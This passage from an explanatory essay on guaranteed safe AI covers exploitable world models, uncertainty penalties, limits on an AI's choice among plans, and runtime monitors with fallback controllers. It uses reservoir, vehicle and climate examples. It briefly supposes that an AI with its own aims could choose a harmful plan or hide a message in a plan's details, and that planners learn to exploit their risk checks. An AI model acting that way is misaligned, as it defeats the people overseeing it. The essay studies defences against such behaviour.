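Such gaps are hard to rule out in general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. It proves that if an agent can adjust its policy slightly in every direction, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. For any other model, some small adjustment raises the policy's score in the model and lowers it in reality. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either.

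The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests, since ranking two almost equally good policies in the wrong order does little harm. It also concerns rankings rather than safety limits. A sound over-approximation can rank many plans wrongly, because it makes some look worse than they are, and still never let an unsafe one pass verification.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A comment on the essay about the optimiser's curse gives an example in which someone must choose among ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each of those boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who goes by the labels alone picks the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins, while someone who marks down the unreliable labels picks the box with 50.

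Planners can do something similar by training several world models and penalising plans on which the models disagree. Tian and colleagues compared this with other remedies on the Wall task.

| Remedy | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep every action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
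| Penalise plans whose actions don't match the predicted movement | 76% |
| Correct the position labels and retrain | 82% |

The disagreement penalty reduced the damage but left much of it, probably because all five models had learned from the same wrong labels. Limiting the actions to a familiar range made results worse on two other tasks.

The most successful penalty used a small extra network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted states. It lowered a plan's score when those actions didn't match the planned ones. Yet when Tian's team doubled the length of the search on the Wall task, success with this penalty fell from 76% to 65%. Once a check is part of the score, the planner also searches for plans that pass the check. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this problem as open: how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator of its risk.

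Penalties also reduce performance, because an agent that avoids every uncertain region can't use anything good there. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) suggests repairing the model instead. Its method finds places where several models disagree, and a person judges which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. Many errors are easy to spot, such as an agent passing through a wall to shorten its route. In mazes of ten by ten cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 88% to 97%. But a program that knew the right answers made those comparisons in place of a person. The method is also aimed at obvious mistakes, and a person watching a simulated storm could not see that its clouds reflect 5% too little sunlight.

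### Shorter plans

Shorter plans also leave the planner less error to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a rule for how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the model's largest error in one step, measured as in the simulation lemma, and let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, in units of the highest reward for one step. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the effective horizon is less than

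√(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.1% and ε = 1, this is about 32 steps. Planning four times as far ahead requires a model 16 times as accurate.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, applied this idea to robot policies that practise inside a video model. They started many of the imagined runs close to the moments that decide success or failure, instead of at the beginning of the task. Partway through training, they also collected new data with the improved policy and updated the model. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that treated its world model as a faithful simulator. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, so shorter runs can't explain all of the improvement.

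Frequent replanning also helps. On the Wall task, a planner that searched for only ten rounds and could make a second plan if the first one failed solved 88% of the problems. But a second plan is useful only if the agent can recover from the first failure, and the operators of a dam can't recover from its collapse by replanning.

### Asking for enough instead of the most

Some of the pressure to select for the model's errors comes from the planner's instructions. A planner told to find the lowest possible risk always has reason to keep searching. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI therefore require specifications that a plan can fully satisfy, so that the search can stop.

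In the example where every plan carries a 1% risk, suppose the planner takes the first plan whose estimated risk is below 2%. About 73% of plans pass, so it rarely needs more than two attempts. The accepted plan's estimated risk is typically about 0.6%, which understates the true risk by less than a factor of two. The true risk of 1% is still within the limit.

This works because ordinary plans already meet the 2% limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the planner would still stop at the first plan that passed, but only after rejecting dozens, and the model would have misjudged every plan the planner accepted. A strict limit therefore selects for the model's errors despite the stopping rule. If ordinary plans aren't safe enough, engineers need a better model or a safer system, because more searching will mostly find plans that the model misjudges.

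The task needs a limit too. If the task is "Save as much water as possible without an overflow", the planner can fully satisfy the safety specification, but the goal of saving as much as possible still pushes it towards the trick with the gates. A fixed target, such as "Supply the town with 5 units a day without an overflow", doesn't create that pressure. Ammann suggests setting problems in this form, with a goal to reach and a set of states to avoid.

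### Limiting the choice among acceptable plans

If many plans pass, the AI still decides which one people carry out. An AI with aims of its own could use that freedom to pick a harmful plan or to hide a message in the details. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving that only one solution is acceptable. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, the designers could instead limit the information that the AI's choice can carry.

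Requiring a unique solution doesn't by itself remove the optimiser's curse. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so someone has to add a rule for choosing one. "The plan with the lowest estimated risk" is usually unique, but it is also the plan whose risk the model is most likely to have underestimated. A rule unrelated to the score, such as a random draw, avoids this.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the plans that pass are in fact dangerous. A random draw picks a dangerous one with probability *f*. If the AI may choose among 2ᵇ randomly drawn plans, which gives it *b* bits of choice, then even in the worst case

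P(dangerous plan) ≤ 2ᵇ × *f*

If one passing plan in a million is dangerous and the AI has ten bits of choice, or 1,024 plans, the chance that it chooses a dangerous one is at most about 0.1%. If it can choose freely among all the passing plans, the chance could be 100%. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a similar compromise called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few percent of options instead of taking the best one.

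The operators give up some performance, because a randomly drawn plan is rarely the best one. They also need *f* to be small. If one passing plan in a hundred is dangerous, a random draw goes wrong 1% of the time, and with ten bits of choice the formula no longer limits the risk.

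## Can monitoring catch a failing model in time?

Limiting an AI's choice of plans makes the errors in its world model harder to exploit but doesn't remove them. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI therefore add a runtime monitor, which switches to a fallback controller if observations stop matching the world model. ARIA's May 2026 thesis, by Ammann, describes such monitoring as "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer of protection behind the proof.

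A monitor only has to detect that the current model has failed, which is often much easier than finding the right model, but it must do so before the harm occurs.

### Turning a proof into a check

A safety proof needs some link to the machine it is supposed to cover. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a safety proof for a bouncing ball, which doesn't make any car safer if someone renames the file "car". One method, ModelPlex, provides this link by deriving a monitor from the proof itself.

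Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, demonstrate it on a water tank. A controller sets the net flow into the tank and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. If the tank's maximum level is *m* and the current level is *x*, the model allows a net inflow of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. The method then has four steps:

1. Prove that the model always meets the safety specification.
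2. Write the monitor's question as a logical formula: could the model have moved from the last measured state to the present one?
3. Simplify the formula with a theorem prover until only arithmetic on measured values is left.
4. Do that arithmetic every time new measurements arrive.

For the tank, the monitor checks that the flow was within its limits, that no more than ε seconds have passed, and that the new level equals the old level plus flow times time. These are the parts of the argument that the theorem prover could not verify in advance, because they depend on what the real tank does.

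Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of successive measurements passes the check, the present state meets the specification. Each passed check shows that the model allows the change between those two measurements. The present state is therefore one the model can reach, and the original proof covers every such state.

The reservoir's ten-day proof assumes that the gates release 5 units a day and that the level rises by at most 3. The operators can check both every morning. If the checks pass for *n* days, the level has risen by at most 3*n* units, even if the operators were wrong about the river. Monitoring can also catch a planner that exploits an error in the model. In the example where closing and reopening the gates made water vanish from the model, after the first day the real reservoir would contain two units more than the model predicted.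 A monitor that measured inflow, release and level would detect this with at least 34 of the 40 units of room left.

Real sensors and clocks are never exact, so a monitor that required measurements to match the model perfectly would raise constant alarms. Mitsch and Platzer deal with this by including the expected measurement errors and disturbances in the model before they prove it safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe. Programmers can also introduce mistakes when they turn the monitor into software, like those Fonseca's team found around verified programs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues address this in *VeriPhy* (2018) with a chain of proofs from the model down to the machine code, and they tested the approach on ordinary robots. The main remaining assumption is that the physical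 surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors check during operation.

All these checks concern what has already happened. If 50 units flow into the reservoir in one day, the next morning's check will fail, but only after the reservoir has overflowed during the night. ModelPlex therefore includes a *prediction monitor*, which tests whether the system would stay safe until the next check even if its behavior deviated from the model by up to some maximum amount. Mitsch and Platzer write that safety guarantees are impossible without such a maximum.

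A simulated tank had a maximum level of 1, and a monitor checked it every two seconds. An unexpected extra inflow added 0.1 to the level before the next check detected it. The fallback then drained the tank in time, but only because the disturbance was small. Ten times as much extra water would have filled even an empty tank between two checks.

### Leaving enough room to recover

Engineers have combined untrusted controllers with trusted ones since the 1990s, in a design called *Simplex*. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified fallback controller when necessary. The capable controller doesn't have to be safe by itself, as long as it keeps the system in a *recoverable* state, one from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.

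A well-known example is an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its fallback as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The system has to take over while that manoeuvre can still clear the terrain, so even a correct alarm would come too late if the aircraft were already ten metres above a mountain.

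*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to decide when to switch: multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the time between decisions, and keep at least that far from the edge of the recoverable region. At the reservoir, the fallback is to open the gates fully, which releases 12 units a day. Let *w* be the highest possible inflow. Until the gates open, the level can rise by *w* − 5 units a day, so the operators need

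free room ≥ (*w* − 5) × (days to detect + days to act)

They may need a day to confirm that inflow has risen above 8, and another to warn people downstream before releasing more water. The table shows how much room different delays require.

| Days to detect and act | Room needed if inflow can reach 10 | Room needed if inflow can reach 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | 28 |
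| 6 | 30 | 42, more than the reservoir has |

The original ten-day plan can leave as little as 10 units of room. It meets the specification if the model is right, but it doesn't keep the reservoir recoverable with a two-day delay and an inflow of up to 12, so the operators would have to release more water earlier. If inflow can reach 15, no amount of room is enough for a flood of unlimited length, because the level keeps rising by 3 units a day even with the gates fully open.

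The monitor replaces the premise that inflow never exceeds 8 with three weaker ones: inflow never exceeds 12, the operators can detect a rise within a day, and the gates open when needed. This is an improvement, but someone still has to justify the inflow limit of 12.

The fallback's recoverable region can also be hard to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that switching rules calculated in advance need little computation to run, but their quality is limited by the mathematical certificates behind them, and restrictive certificates make the system switch too often. Some newer designs do more of the calculation during operation.

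One of these is the *black-box Simplex* design that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends. Before each action, software simulates the action followed by the fallback's plan for returning to safety. If the simulated sequence is safe, the system stores the plan and carries out the action. If not, it follows the plan stored at the previous step. This design doesn't require proving in advance that the fallback always works.

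But the simulation uses the world model. Suppose the reservoir has 7 units of room and the AI proposes releasing only 2 today. With inflow at the modelled ceiling of 8, the level rises by 6, leaving one unit of room, and the gates can then open, so the software approves the action. If 12 units arrive instead, the level rises by 10 and the reservoir overflows before the stored plan begins. The recovery check must allow for more than the model's normal behaviour if it is to protect against a wrong model.

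### When the fallback fails too

A monitor can detect problems nobody thought of. If debris clogs the outlet, for example, the water level rises faster than the model allows, and the morning check detects this even though no engineer considered debris. But if the fallback releases water through the same outlet, it may fail too.

Whatever makes the model wrong often weakens the fallback too. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a car that drives from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. A monitor might notice that the wheels aren't behaving as predicted and request a fallback, although the paper presents this sequence as a hypothesis, not a guarantee. If the fallback is braking, it also depends on friction. A car travelling at 72 km/h can stop in about 25 metres on dry asphalt but needs about 200 metres on ice with an eighth of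 the friction.

The same paper recommends that engineers examine everything the main controller and the fallback share, such as sensors, power and processors. At the reservoir, a single stuck gauge could give the AI, the monitor and the fallback the same wrong reading. A second gauge of the same make may stick for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about machine learning, where copies of a system tend to share design faults. It argues for backups that use different methods or sensors, and applies the idea to how autonomous vehicles perceive their surroundings. For the dam's operators, a rain gauge in the hills would provide a different kind of evidence and earlier warning.

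Some systems have no safe state to return to. The climate agent that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a monitor found that this was disrupting rainfall, stopping at once would be unsafe, because the particles would fall out within a few years and the warming they had masked would return quickly. A fallback would have to reduce the spraying gradually, so the harm to rainfall would continue for years after the alarm.

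### Failures too rare to observe

A monitor can only compare the model with events that happen. If the model understates the risk of a rare disaster, observations may match its predictions until the disaster happens.

The 3/*n* limit that applied to the river records also applies to a monitor's clean record. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so *n* trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

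| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a day | Time needed at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 100 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 27 years | 3 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 8,200 years | 35 days |

A single failure during those trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. A robot that makes a decision every second can gather evidence about one-in-a-million errors in about a month, while a reservoir can't do so in the lifetime of any dam. Even the robot's evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because decisions one second apart are hardly independent. A thousand robots could collect three million seconds of experience in 50 minutes, but if they all worked in the same quiet warehouse, the data wouldn't cover busy days.

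Tracking near misses can help reveal a failing model earlier. If robots come dangerously close to people a hundred times as often as they hit them, a change in the rate of close passes shows up much sooner than a change in the rate of collisions. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) treats safety as a control problem that includes detecting anomalies and near misses, and adds that the design of a safe system is never finished. Tracking near misses is useful for failures that build up through smaller ones, but it offers less protection against a failure with no milder version, such as a flaw in a dam's foundations that shows no sign until the water reaches a new height.

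### Tests that operators can check every day

Suppose that under the reservoir model, inflow exceeds 8 on at most 1% of days, and the operators must decide how many such days are enough to reject the model. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is valid if they run it once, on an amount of data they chose beforehand. If they repeat it every morning as the data grow, they will eventually reject even a correct model.

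*Sequential tests* avoid this. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with £1. After each day with inflow above 8, the money is multiplied by 5, and after every other day by 95/99, or about 0.96. If the chance of a high day is exactly 1%, these bets are fair:

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 95/99 = 1

If the chance is lower, the gambler loses on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching £20. The operators can therefore check the total every morning for as long as they like and reject the model if it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a correct model. The days don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a high day never exceeds 1% given everything that has happened so far.

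Ville's result limits false alarms but not the delay before a true one. If high inflow really occurs on 5% of days, the gambler takes about three months on average to reach £20. By then the river has exceeded 8 about four times. That is quick enough if the gates can cope with each high day, but too slow if the first one causes an overflow.

The delay also grows if the model starts out correct and fails later. After 100 days without high inflow, the gambler has less than 2p left and needs a much longer run of wins. The operators can fix this by topping the money up to £1 whenever it falls lower, but then even a correct model will eventually cause a false alarm. If they sound the alarm at £1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 days apart on average.

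Instead of rejecting the model, the operators can keep adjusting its margin. Standard conformal prediction calculates a margin from past errors on the assumption that tomorrow resembles the recorded days. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced an *adaptive* version in 2021 that doesn't need this assumption. Let α be the miss rate the operators want, and α*ₜ* the rate they use to calculate the margin on day *t*. After each day they update it:

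α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − miss*ₜ*)

where miss*ₜ* is 1 if inflow exceeded the ceiling and 0 if it didn't. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss on the first day lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the margin. Each day without a miss raises the rate by half a point and narrows the margin again. If the rate falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite.

With these settings, the share of misses over *T* days can exceed 10% by at most 2.9/*T*. This holds for any sequence of weather, even one designed to defeat the method, because a few misses in quick succession make the margin infinite, and no more can occur until the rate recovers. The share is at most 2.9 percentage points above the target after 100 days, and at most 0.3 points above it after 1,000 days.

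But the method guarantees only a long-run average miss rate. It doesn't limit the chance of a miss tomorrow, and all the misses could fall on flood days. It also widens the margin only after a miss. That is acceptable for a water company that can buy extra supplies when a forecast fails, but too late for an operator whose first miss destroys the dam.

### Fast and slow feedback

Weather forecasters work under almost ideal conditions for this kind of correction. A bad forecast can do harm, but it doesn't prevent a better one the next day. Forecasters start new forecasts from fresh observations several times a day, so earlier errors don't simply keep growing. They can also estimate a model's typical errors from thousands of past forecasts and correct for them.

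Even daily feedback can be too slow. When Hurricane Lee strengthened rapidly, the network that had never trained on strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken. A monitor could have detected the error within a day, which is soon enough to stop using the network but perhaps too late to evacuate a large coastal city if the storm had been close to land.

A forecast can act as a monitor. Forecasters predicted the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave several days ahead. If the dam's operators can trust a three-day warning of heavy rain, they can open the gates before the water arrives. By the formula for free room, each day of warning reduces the free room needed by up to 7 units when inflow can reach 12.

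Correction works less well when feedback is slower. Forecasters have far fewer past cases to use in correcting seasonal rainfall forecasts, and many of these forecasts remain unreliable. Climate modellers needed decades of observations to establish that the tropical Pacific was not warming as most models predicted, and they still disagree about why. A monitor on a climate agent would take just as long to detect such an error, and the agent would be changing the climate in the meantime.

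Some recent proposals try to use feedback before anything goes wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* suggests that an agent should keep estimating how far it can trust its world model in each situation. In its example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never recorded the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has better data.

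This monitor would be valuable because it reacts to missing evidence before a collision. The paper acknowledges that current estimates of model error are often static and based on the assumption that the data don't change or that the agent has already explored everything. It also suggests sending the agent to collect more data where its guarantee is weak. A robot can approach the shortcut slowly and look for forklifts, but nobody can explore a dam's response to an extreme flood that way.

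### Does an open world rule out proof?

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that proving safety in an open world "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. In an open world, a system can meet things that nobody included in the model, such as a new kind of scooter in front of a self-driving car. To prove the car safe, engineers would have to measure exactly how much uncertainty these gaps in their knowledge create.

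*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes this objection and replies that a specification can list the states a particular system must avoid, and doesn't have to capture safety in general. A Simplex design narrows the task further, because the verifier only has to show that the fallback can still recover.

This is a good reply when every danger has to show up in something the operators can measure. For example, a reservoir can fill for many unforeseen reasons, but they all raise the water level. The operators need an upper bound on how fast the level can rise and a fallback that works at that speed, but they don't need a probability for each cause.

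Dietterich's objection then applies to the limit. If another dam upstream collapses, the reservoir could fill within hours, and an engineer who didn't think of that would have set the limit too low. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly says that machine learning developers can prepare for a change they anticipate but usually can't predict which unexpected situations a system will meet. Dietterich is right that nobody can prove safety in an open world without assumptions, but an assumption about how fast water can rise is much easier to check, and to enforce with a gate upstream, than one about everything that might happen in the river's catchment.

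Learned world models make this harder, because a monitor needs explicit assumptions to compare with observations. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models often predict well without any explicit statement of the conditions on which a safety claim depends. A self-driving car, for example, has to detect that fog has reduced visibility below the tested range and work out how that changes its safe speed. A network that only predicts the next few seconds of traffic may not enable the car to do either.

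For some harms, a monitor has nothing suitable to measure. A DNA synthesiser that produces part of a dangerous virus works as it does on any other order, so its temperature, speed and error rate match the world model. The first observation that contradicts the model may be a patient in a hospital, weeks after the sequence has shipped, and switching to a fallback controller then would not recall the sequence.
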